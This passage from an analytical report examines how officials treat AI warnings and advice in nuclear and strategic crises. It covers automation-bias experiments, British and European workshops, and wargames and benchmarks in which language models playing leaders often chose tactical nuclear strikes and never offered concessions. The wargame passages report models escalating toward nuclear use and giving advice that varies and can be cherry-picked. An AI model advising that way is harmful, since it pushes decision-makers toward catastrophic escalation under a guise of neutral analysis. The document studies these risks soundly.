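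The distinction matters for missile warning because crews deal mostly with false alarms, and there has never been a nuclear attack for their system to miss. Their experience therefore gives them many reasons to doubt an alarm but almost no reason to doubt the system when it detects nothing. If designers make a sensor more sensitive so that it misses less, they also give the crew more practice at dismissing its alarms.

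Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who rarely catch a mistake stop looking for one. The low error rates at West Point therefore call for caution, because participants judged only ten pictures in about 12 minutes and couldn't have grown complacent the way they might after months of correct answers.

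The aircraft task could not test errors of omission. Participants in the control condition received no advice, but they also had no chance to revise their answer, so the task could not show whether the lack of advice made them careless. To test for such errors, officers could instead watch a radar picture in which the AI flags most threats but leaves out a few, while a control group watches the same picture without the AI. If the officers with the AI missed more of the unflagged threats, they would be relying too much on its warnings. Israeli commanders who expected ample warning from agents and sensors in 1973 and 2023 made a similar mistake.

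Horowitz and Kahn's main results combine false alarms, in which the AI identifies a friendly aircraft as an enemy, with misses, in which it identifies an enemy aircraft as friendly. Researchers could separate the two in the existing data to see whether people accept a false alarm, the error that would have mattered most in Petrov's bunker, more readily than a miss.

### From aircraft to intentions

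Every picture in the aircraft task has a right answer, which participants can usually find by comparing a tail or wing tip with a guide. An officer reading a warning may identify the object correctly and still not know what it means. Russian radar operators in 1995 saw a real rocket and Israeli analysts in 1973 saw real troops, but both groups had to judge intentions, which they could not determine from the features of the rocket or the troops.

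The participants also had no history with the adversary. Nobody told them that its submarines always put to sea before a war, or that the situation resembled 1941, so the experiments cannot show how doctrine or analogy affects the way people treat AI advice. Nor do the cadets' results show that training would protect them when they read warnings of war. An officer who rejects a wrong label on an aircraft because he knows the shape of its wings can still accept a wrong warning because it fits what his service has taught him.

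A choice between two labels is also too crude to detect much confirmation bias. If a participant thinks an aircraft is probably hostile and the AI agrees, he gives the same answer whether the advice made him certain or had no effect. The bias would be strongest in these cases, but it would not appear in the data. Asking for a probability before and after the advice would reveal any change in confidence.

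An experiment on doctrine could use the same method. Researchers would randomly give officers one of two briefings about an adversary, one comparing it to Japan in 1941 and the other to NATO during Able Archer 83. Each officer would estimate the chance of an attack, see an alert from a sensor with known error rates, and estimate again. The briefings are meant to give the two groups different starting estimates. But they don't change the sensor's accuracy, so by Bayes' rule the alert should multiply both groups' odds by the same factor. If it raised the odds by a much larger factor among officers who already expected an attack, those officers would be trusting the sensor because the alert matched what they already believed.

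## How decision-makers treat AI output in interviews and simulated crises

In the aircraft experiments, each participant worked alone to label pictures. Senior officials usually decide in groups, have to judge an adversary's intentions, and see an AI's output only after analysts have worked it into a report. Researchers have studied these conditions through interviews, workshops and wargames, which come closer to a real crisis than the aircraft task but involve fewer people and looser controls. Several recent wargames used language models instead of people as players, so they show what advice an official might get but not how the official would treat it.

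### What British officials said in 2023 and 2024

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how senior officials would treat intelligence produced with the help of machine learning. Two British intelligence bodies, GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024, CETaS held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff. It also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented output from a plausible machine-learning system.

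The 16 officials were more sceptical of the AI's output than they would normally be of other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted its output confirmed by sources that people could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would open an investigation based on its output, but they would not take high-stakes action on that output alone.

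This caution resembles dual phenomenology, and it makes sense for a threat to an election, which officials can investigate for days. But it helps only if the confirmation is independent. An analyst who looks for reports that support an AI alert will probably find some. Wohlstetter similarly found that there had been good evidence for every wrong interpretation before Pearl Harbor.

The officials differed over how much they needed to know about the software. A few asked how its developers had trained and tested it and how it had performed in the past. Others knew too little to use the answers, and one said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." People with technical knowledge led the discussion, and the rest could not take part in some of it. In a real crisis, a group like this might defer to the colleague who understands the software, which is a different risk from deferring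 to the software.

Interviewees generally thought most finished reports need only state that AI was used, because the analyst who wrote the report was responsible for accounting for the software's limits. One argued that a report has gone wrong if it requires "any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". In the exercise, by contrast, one senior official would not have made a policy decision without discussing the model with an expert.

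One interviewee thought that agencies risked an "intelligence failure" if they couldn't use AI on growing volumes of data. But Hughes and colleagues, citing a different interview, warn that analysts may pay less attention to other sources when a tool quickly returns the answer they expect.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to its accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single confidence rating. That would make reports easier to read, but it could hide what a reader of warnings most needs to know, which is how often alerts are false and how often attacks are missed. Suppose a cautious model and a sensitive model each assess 1,000 situations, of which 100 lead to an attack. The cautious model flags 50 of the attacks and nothing else. The sensitive model flags all 100 attacks and 50 harmless situations as well. Both are right 95 percent of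 the time, but the cautious model misses half the attacks, while a third of the sensitive model's alerts are false.

The study records what a small number of people said when chatbots were still new to government. The officials in the exercise knew researchers were watching them, which may have made them more careful. The researchers did not show a second group the same intelligence without mentioning AI, so their finding of extra scepticism rests on a comparison with normal practice rather than a measured difference. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less reassurance as they got used to the technology. Officials might answer the same questions differently now that Maven is in wide military use.

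### One crisis played three times

More recent evidence comes from a workshop run by the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based network of current and former European leaders. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes how groups went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The participants belonged to ELN's network for younger leaders and included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers.

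In the first round, the groups had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions. In the second, the organisers added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. These remained in the final round, but the software also flagged points where bias might enter the group's reasoning. It did this before the group discussed its choice, and it did not recommend a decision.

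The participants identified seven biases that they thought mattered most in a nuclear crisis.

| Bias | What it means | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overestimating how well one can manage events | Escalating in the belief that one can easily stop or go back |
| Inherent bad faith | Assuming that the adversary is hostile and deceptive | Dismissing a genuine offer to talk |
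| Peaceful defensive image | Seeing one's own moves as defensive and the adversary's similar moves as aggressive | Justifying a pre-emptive step |
| Perceptual bias | Filling gaps in the evidence with existing beliefs | Misreading satellite images or intercepted messages |
| Interpersonal bias | Deferring to senior or like-minded colleagues | Keeping doubts quiet |
| Overconfidence | Being too sure of one's own judgement or systems | Underestimating the adversary or trusting a tool too much |
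| Worst-case thinking | Giving priority to very unlikely catastrophes | Acting "just in case" on an ambiguous signal |

These biases overlap, and the list shows which ones participants considered important, not how often each occurs. Most would be familiar to readers of Jervis.

The assumption of bad faith appeared before play began. When organisers asked about cooperative gestures in a crisis, participants quickly brought up *maskirovka*, the Russian military tradition of deception, and many assumed that any conciliatory signal would be a trick. They had not yet seen any software output, so they would have brought this belief to whatever output they saw later. A group that reads both threats and peace offers as signs of hostility has the same problem as an officer who thinks an attack is more likely both when an alarm sounds and when it doesn't.

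During the simulation, an AI tool gave the groups predictions and warnings, often on dashboards with graphs and confidence intervals. When its output matched a group's expectations, members tended to take it as support for their view. One said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." When the output contradicted them, they were more likely to set it aside than to explore why. Few groups described moments when users would stop to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error. Participants also thought a reassuring prediction, such as a low probability of conflict, could tempt leaders to take bigger risks.

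This selective trust is not always a mistake. Suppose a group puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent, and a model gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. A prediction of no attack is then about 97 percent likely to be right, but a prediction of an attack is only about 31 percent likely to be right. The group has good reason to doubt such a warning, but it should still raise its estimate from 10 percent to about 31 percent rather than dismiss the prediction. Pogrebna and Paul give no estimates from before and after the groups saw the tool's output, so we cannot tell how far the groups' doubts were justified.

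The workshop report's summary says trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective", but the report gives participants' reflections rather than measured effects. Much of the detailed account is about how participants thought real leaders might behave, and it doesn't state how many people took part or how often they rejected the tool's advice. The reflections are useful because they suggest what to test and are consistent with Jervis's account of how people handle evidence, but they don't show how common selective trust is among officials.

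Because the rounds ran in a fixed order, every group had been through the crisis twice before receiving prompts about bias. Any improvement in their decisions could therefore have come from the prompts or from experience, and tiredness could have hidden a real benefit. To separate these effects, organisers would need to take groups new to the crisis and randomly choose which ones receive prompts. Pogrebna and Paul do not compare decisions made with and without prompts, so the workshop provides no evidence yet that the prompts work.

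### Wargames with experienced players

Some wargames do assign conditions at random. For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players advised the imaginary Green State, which had to protect an ally from a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple State had adopted AI. The other group was told only that the extent of adoption was unknown. Everything else was the same, including Purple State's moves, which the organisers had scripted to escalate the crisis.

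In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 percent of players in each group combined several types of response. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation.

The games are too small to support that conclusion. If the players were split evenly into two groups, an experiment of this size would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25 percent of one group choosing an option and 75 percent of the other. The games also varied only what players knew about a rival's AI, and players received no AI advice to accept or reject.

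Players worried that Purple State's automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. CSIS considers this unlikely because a model trained on past events would learn that wars are rare. That may be true of a model trained on real history, but attacks may be far more common in simulated training data than in reality. A model trained on such data will overestimate the danger unless its developers correct for the difference.

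*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game, in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president in an imaginary crisis with China. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers randomly described the weapon as more or less accurate, and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second part, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next.

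Whether China wanted to escalate affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This seems to conflict with the War College survey, in which officers trusted precise systems more, and with the West Point experiment, in which cadets followed well-tested advisers more often. The experts may have cared more about China's intentions than about the weapon's specifications, or the game may have missed a moderate effect because it had only about 24 teams for each level of accuracy. Officers may also say that accuracy matters to them but give it little weight in a crisis.

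Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to use the AI weapon for automated targeting more often. These results are dated because developers have since released much more capable models.

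The simulated discussions were poor too, with what the researchers described as a "farcical harmony" between the imaginary team members. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An official who used one of these models to rehearse a debate among advisers would have heard very little disagreement.

None of these games tested whether experienced officials can tell good AI advice from bad. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) discusses how experimental wargames could help researchers study AI decision support in nuclear crises. Organisers could measure selective trust by using the design of the aircraft experiments, but they would need many more than 29 players.

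### Do language models lean towards escalation?

An official might ask a language model what a warning means or how to respond to it. If the model tends to recommend making threats, the official may mistake its advice for neutral analysis.

In an influential early test published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the test as a 14-day simulated crisis with 27 possible actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five models escalated, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that they did so even from neutral starting conditions. Those models are now long out of date, and *Managing Escalation* found that simple interventions substantially reduced escalation, which suggests that the tendency was not fixed.

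*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it would do, then chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the game made some actions more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

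GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, which may have contributed to the difference. If time pressure was the cause, a model's advice could change most in the crises where officials have the least time to question it.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the design of such games causes much of the escalation. In their own wargame, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, AI players set their own goals and described their actions freely. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, even after the analysts gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. The states used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own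 terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit that they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of actions made the difference. Their explanation is still plausible, because every one of Payne's games produced a winner, and a model that has to win has less reason to offer concessions. Others blame the training data, which may contain far more writing about threats and deterrence than about compromise. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, with and without set goals and with and without a fixed list of actions. This would be an easy way to test how much the game's design affects the results.

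They also cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of simulations. In Payne's main results, 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels, which need not involve using a weapon.

The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used separate questions instead of a long contest. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers put each version of each question to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

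The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, but every model chose to use them less than 2 percent of the time. The contrast with Payne's games fits the idea that the set-up matters a great deal, though the models and scenarios also differed. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so we do not know whether 23 percent is higher than the rate among generals would be. In some scenarios, a threat might be the sensible answer.

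### How a model's leaning could pass for analysis

An official who asks a question once will not see how much the answer can vary. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five on average, someone who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. A staff member who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one, then show the minister only that answer.

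A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions, but it chose nuclear use most often. League and Dawson compare this kind of error to a butcher's thumb on a scale, where weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong weight. To find the error, someone has to compare the model with something else.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but only 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues are right not to call this a bias, because countries do have different nuclear doctrines. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But if the same assumptions about North Korea affect how a model interprets a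 North Korean missile launch, officials who share those assumptions would be counting them twice by treating the model's assessment as independent evidence.

Wording can have a similar effect. Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear choices by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and GLM and by 8 for DeepSeek. The other five models showed no significant increase. An official who already fears the worst may describe the situation in similar terms without noticing, and then take the model's answer as confirmation.

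A model can also make an adversary seem more rational than it is. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame for NATO defence attachés, the AI adversary behaved in a "highly rationalized" way that could understate the effects of a leader's psychology and domestic politics. An official who relied on such a model might dismiss signs of an attack because attacking would be a bad decision for the adversary.

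The models in Payne's games also had to forecast their opponents' next moves. They were often fairly accurate, but some of their worst errors came just before an attack. In one game, Gemini forecast a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign. Israeli intelligence officers made a similar mistake in 1973 and 2023.

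Models can also rely on historical precedent. When League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. If a model does the same with a modern crisis, an official who asks whether a military build-up resembles 1941 could get a fluent account of 1941 that ignores how the present situation differs.

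## Safeguards in analysis

Most of the methods for stopping analysts and officials from fitting evidence to their expectations are older than AI-driven warning. American and British agencies adopted many of them after the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Several are structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for making an analyst's assumptions and alternatives explicit. Most of the methods take longer than a missile alert allows, so they are mainly useful for strategic warning. The table gives rough estimates for methods that nobody has timed.

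| Method | What it targets | Time it takes | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Confirmation bias | Half a day to learn, hours to use | Several controlled tests, mostly disappointing |
| Key-assumptions check | Outdated or unstated beliefs | An hour or two | Mainly users' experience |
| US analytic standards | Overconfidence, hidden assumptions | Part of writing and reviewing a report | No clear test of accuracy |
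| Red team or devil's advocate | Groupthink | Days to months | Mainly case histories |
| Likenesses and differences | Misleading analogies | Minutes to an hour | Mainly case histories |
| Training in probability and bias | Overconfidence, confirmation bias, neglect of priors | Minutes to a few hours | Some encouraging controlled tests |
| AI as a challenger | Groupthink, fixation on one option | Seconds to produce, longer to assess | Workshops without control groups |

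In the main experiments on these methods, participants judged evidence that researchers had written, not an AI system's output, so any benefit for AI-driven warning is an extrapolation.

### One alert and four explanations

Suppose a machine-learning system that monitors satellite images raises its risk score for a border region because it detected an armoured division moving towards the frontier. An analyst who expects war will probably interpret the movement as preparation for an attack, while a colleague who expects the annual exercise will interpret it as part of that exercise. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the procedure Heuer developed, requires both to consider the same list of explanations.

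In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst first lists explanations that cannot be true together and that cover all the likely possibilities. Because this alert came from software, one of them should be that the software is wrong. She then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that conflicts with an explanation scores −1, or −2 if the conflict is strong. Evidence that fits gets a positive rating, but positive ratings do not count towards the total.

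| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Show of force | Software error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alert | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The foreign ministry denies planning an attack | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A different satellite photographs the tanks on trains | Fits | Fits | Fits | −2 |
| The division's radio traffic stops | Fits | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Blood supplies reach field hospitals near the border | Fits | −1 | Fits | −1 |
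| Reservists receive tickets home for next week | −1 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Total | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The first two rows do not affect the ranking because they fit every explanation. The alert fits both analysts' views, so it gives no reason to prefer either, although the analyst who expects war and her colleague may each feel that it supports their own. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged.

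But evidence that fits two explanations can still favor one of them. If the system raises its score before 90 percent of attacks and during 30 percent of exercises, an alert fits both explanations but triples the odds of an attack relative to an exercise. An analyst using ACH would ignore this difference. To judge whether an alert is informative, the analyst needs to know how often the system raises its score during exercises as well as before attacks.

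ACH ranks attack first because the least evidence conflicts with it, but changing one rating could erase that lead. If the analyst decided that the reservists' tickets conflicted strongly with an attack, the total for attack would fall to −2, the same as for an exercise and a show of force. ACH includes a step in which analysts check how much their conclusion depends on a few such ratings.

It has no step for prior probabilities. Suppose that among similar build-ups in the past, there were 18 exercises for every attack. Suppose also that radio silence is twice as likely before an attack as during an exercise, that forward blood supplies are six times as likely, and that tickets home are a quarter as likely. If these signs are independent and the alert itself has a ratio of 1, the odds of an attack against an exercise are

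(1 ÷ 18) × 2 × 6 × ¼ = 1 ÷ 6.

An exercise is still six times as likely as an attack, even though ACH ranks attack first. If those were the only two explanations left, the chance of an attack would be about 14 percent, which is high enough to justify precautions. A minister could not have learned this from the ACH totals, because they are not probabilities.

Analysts also get no guidance on evidence that overlaps, such as alerts from two AI models that use the same satellite images. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment in which people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. This tendency was stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

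### What happened when analysts used the method

In the most informative study, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to receive half a day of ACH training before or after a test. The analysts had been in the job for 14 months on average.

Analysts had to decide which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They learned 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and language, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, assuming the facts were independent, he most likely belonged to the second-largest tribe (46 percent), followed by the largest (31 percent).

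| What analysts did | Trained in ACH | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the facts separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The trained analysts were more thorough but no more accurate. They were also much less likely to use the population shares, which are not part of ACH. Some totals are below 25 because the researchers could not score some untrained analysts' answers.

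Just five of the trained analysts followed the rule to count only the evidence against each tribe. Most people in both groups weighed evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider an advantage because it loses less information. Of the 20 untrained analysts whose approach could be classified, only four relied entirely on supporting evidence. The bias that ACH is supposed to correct was therefore not very common even without training, at least among people who did not already favour a tribe.

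The same analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Karvetski and Mandel summarise the ACH group as less coherent and marginally less accurate. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the average total was 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. With so few people, neither the difference in totals nor the difference in accuracy was statistically clear, so the results are better evidence that ACH did not help than that it did harm. Simply adjusting each analyst's four answers to add up to 100 percent helped far more, cutting the average error by about a third.

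Karvetski and Mandel tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with evidence meant to be closer to what analysts get. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases in which two informants described a suspect. The evidence used words such as "likely", and codes showed how reliable each informant was. Because cases with such vague evidence have no single correct answer, the researchers measured whether people's judgements were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the terms. ACH gave no advantage on any of these measures.

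People using ACH also tended to give weight to evidence that favoured neither side. If an informant's report has a 50 percent chance of being true, it supports what the informant said no more than the opposite, but a reader may still lean towards what the informant said. An official who sees "50 percent chance of attack" on a dashboard could make the same mistake.

Other results are mixed. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without analytic experience but not in experienced analysts. According to Karvetski and Mandel, a 2019 experiment by the intelligence scholar Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Many studies in this field are small, though Whitesmith points out that a study with a sample below 50 can still be strong enough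 to detect an effect.

Defenders of ACH can reply that such tests are short and artificial. Real analysts do not receive a complete list of explanations with exact percentages, and half a day is little time to learn a new method. Dhami and colleagues answer that the tribe problem should have been easier than real work. If ACH does not help people weigh clean evidence, they see no reason to expect it to help when evidence is ambiguous, incomplete or deceptive.

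That answer is convincing about how ACH weighs evidence, because a messier problem would not fix a scoring rule that ignores priors. It is less convincing about ACH's other purposes. The analysts in the experiment were given the four possible tribes, so the test could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. None of them had spent years publicly defending one of the answers, so it also could not show whether ACH helps people reconsider a view they are committed to. A better test would have analysts commit to a view first, leave the true explanation off the list, and give them days instead of a few hours.

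Analysts also have to be willing to use the method. Dhami and colleagues cite a study of army intelligence officers who resisted it after training and repeated instructions. A British defence handbook uses the name ACH for a different procedure, in which analysts score how likely the evidence would be if each explanation were true and then add up all the scores. This is closer to Bayes' rule, but the rule multiplies odds rather than adding scores. The evidence so far favours using the matrix to record what an analyst considered and working out the probabilities separately.

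### Checking assumptions and enforcing standards

In a key-assumptions check, the team writes down its main judgement and everything that must be true for it to hold. For each assumption, members ask why they believe it, whether it might once have been true but no longer is, and what evidence would show it is false. Israeli analysts in 1973 could have written "Egypt will not attack without long-range bombers" and asked whether a smaller war would need them.

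For an AI alert, the list of assumptions should include some about the software. A rise in the risk score indicates more tanks only if the system receives images of the border as often as before. If a new satellite has doubled the number of images, the system may be detecting tanks that were already there. The team might also be assuming that the supplier has not changed the alert threshold, or that the adversary still moves its forces as it did in the training data. Listing these assumptions reminds analysts to check them, and most take only a telephone call to check.

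The method can fail because people find it hard to write down an assumption they have never noticed, though a colleague from another team may see it at once. A team can also list 20 assumptions, mark them all "well supported" and leave its analysis unchanged.

In the United States, some safeguards are compulsory. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets standards for analytic reports. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and explain whether and why their view has changed. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 percent. It requires analysts to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement, so that readers do not confuse the two.

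These rules are hard to apply to AI output. A risk score combines data with its developers' assumptions, even though it looks like information from a source. If an analyst turns a score of 0.7 into "likely", the reader will assume that someone has judged the chance of attack to be 55 to 80 percent. That wording is justified only if the system is well calibrated. Otherwise, the analyst should report what the system detected and how often similar alerts have been wrong, then give a separate judgement of what the detection means.

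A reviewer can much more easily check whether a report lists alternatives than whether the analyst took them seriously. The directive's standards also include accuracy, but as Friedman noted, American agencies have resisted collecting systematic data on it, so it is unclear whether the standards have improved forecasts or only made reports more transparent. A former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief also complains that policymakers have uneven training in understanding probabilistic warnings, and that agencies have invested far more in producing intelligence than in preparing people to use it.

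### Red teams, devil's advocates and ritual dissent

Another approach gives someone the job of disagreeing. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whatever he believes. A red team either does the same as a group or plays the adversary and looks for ways to defeat its own side's plans. Both are meant to counter groupthink by making it safe to disagree.

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small devil's advocate unit to write papers against the main assessment and send them to senior officers. The unit still existed in 2023, when Israel was surprised again, so having such a unit does not guarantee that a surprise will be prevented. But the 2023 failure is only weak evidence that the idea is useless, because there is no public count of how often the unit corrected a mistake or argued against an assessment that was right.

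A devil's advocate is assigned to object, which makes his objections less informative. If he objects to every assessment, the objection itself is no evidence that an assessment is wrong, and colleagues can learn only from his reasons. Suppose another analyst objects to 40 percent of wrong assessments and 5 percent of right ones. By Bayes' rule, her objection multiplies the odds that the assessment is wrong by eight. If her colleagues had put that chance at 10 percent, they should raise it to 47 percent before hearing her argument.

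Busy officials may treat an appointed critic's argument as a formality, as Betts warned, and still feel that they have considered the other side. Dissent becomes a ritual when everyone knows in advance who will object and when, and that it will change nothing. Something like this happened to George Ball, a sincere critic, in the 1965 debate over Vietnam. Colleagues came to treat him as the administration's devil's advocate, which made it easier for them to listen to his opposition and then ignore it.

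A few arrangements could make the critic's review less likely to become a formality. The critic could see the raw evidence, including alerts that the main team dismissed, instead of just the finished report. Leaders could be required to reply in writing and name the evidence that would change their minds. An agency could also rotate the role and record how often critics turn out to be right. These proposals are sensible but rest on reasoning about incentives, not on trials.

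Red teams have biases of their own. In 1976, the CIA's director let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet power. Its members already thought the estimates were too mild, and they concluded the same after their review. When they saw no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines, they suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. Critics who treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment are fitting the evidence to their beliefs, which is the fault they are supposed to correct. By contrast, the September 2023 red teams in Israel largely agreed with the view they were examining.

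A group's make-up may matter more than its members' job titles. In *The CACHE study*, Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) had students analyse evidence alone or in groups. People showed much less bias when they worked alone or in groups with mixed views than in groups that agreed from the start. There were only nine groups of three, so the finding is tentative. It suggests a simple precaution, which is to have analysts write down their own reading of an AI alert before they discuss it.

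### Likenesses and differences

None of these methods deals directly with historical comparisons. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, proposed a short test for such comparisons in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list how each past event that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs. They ask what lesson the event might hold only after making these lists.

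Suppose an official reads the alert about the armoured division and says, "This is February 2022 again," meaning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Both cases involve troops near a border, official denials and medical supplies moving forward. But Russia had massed well over 100,000 troops on several sides of Ukraine, whereas the alert concerns a single division, and these reservists have tickets home. One division might carry out a raid but could not conquer a large country, so the comparison suggests the wrong kind of attack even if an attack is coming.

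The official should also try a second comparison. In the spring of 2021, Russia massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine and then announced that it would withdraw them. Anyone who remembers only one of the two build-ups will conclude from 2022 that they lead to war or from 2021 that they are bluffs. An official who looks at both can ask what distinguished them while they were still under way.

For any warning, Neustadt and May also suggested asking officials what new facts would change their minds, and by when. They took the question from a doctor, Russell Alexander, who asked in 1976 what evidence should make the American government reconsider its plan to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government went ahead. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after reports of a rare paralysing illness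 among vaccinated people.

The test is quick and needs no mathematics, which makes it easier for ministers to use. But Neustadt and May supported it with case histories and teaching experience, not controlled trials, and an official who is attached to an analogy can fill the list of likenesses and leave the list of differences nearly empty. Having a different person write each list might help. Officials could also use a language model to find comparisons they had not thought of, though someone would have to check the historical facts.

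### Training in probability and bias

Training has better experimental support than the procedures. Friedman's two-minute text made officials less overconfident, at least immediately afterwards. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study in which intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two competing explanations and then chose one. Across eight problems, only 53 percent always chose the explanation they had rated as more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83 percent did.

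The training taught analysts to draw a tree of whole numbers instead of working with percentages. Suppose that of 1,000 military build-ups, 50 lead to an attack. An AI system flags 45 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950. Of its 235 alerts, 45 are real, so an alert means about a 19 percent chance of attack. Many people who would struggle with the formula can follow this count. Once an analyst has drawn the tree for a system, a colleague can use it in seconds.

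The analyst still has to supply the numbers in the tree. If she writes down 500 attacks instead of 50 because her service teaches that build-ups mean war, she will get the wrong answer even though her arithmetic is correct. But because she has written her assumption down, someone else can dispute it.

Dhami and colleagues point to an interactive video game for reducing confirmation bias. The game measured players' bias, explained it and let them practise with feedback. A single session reduced bias immediately and still had an effect at least two months later. It is unclear whether the training would help players handle a real warning at work.

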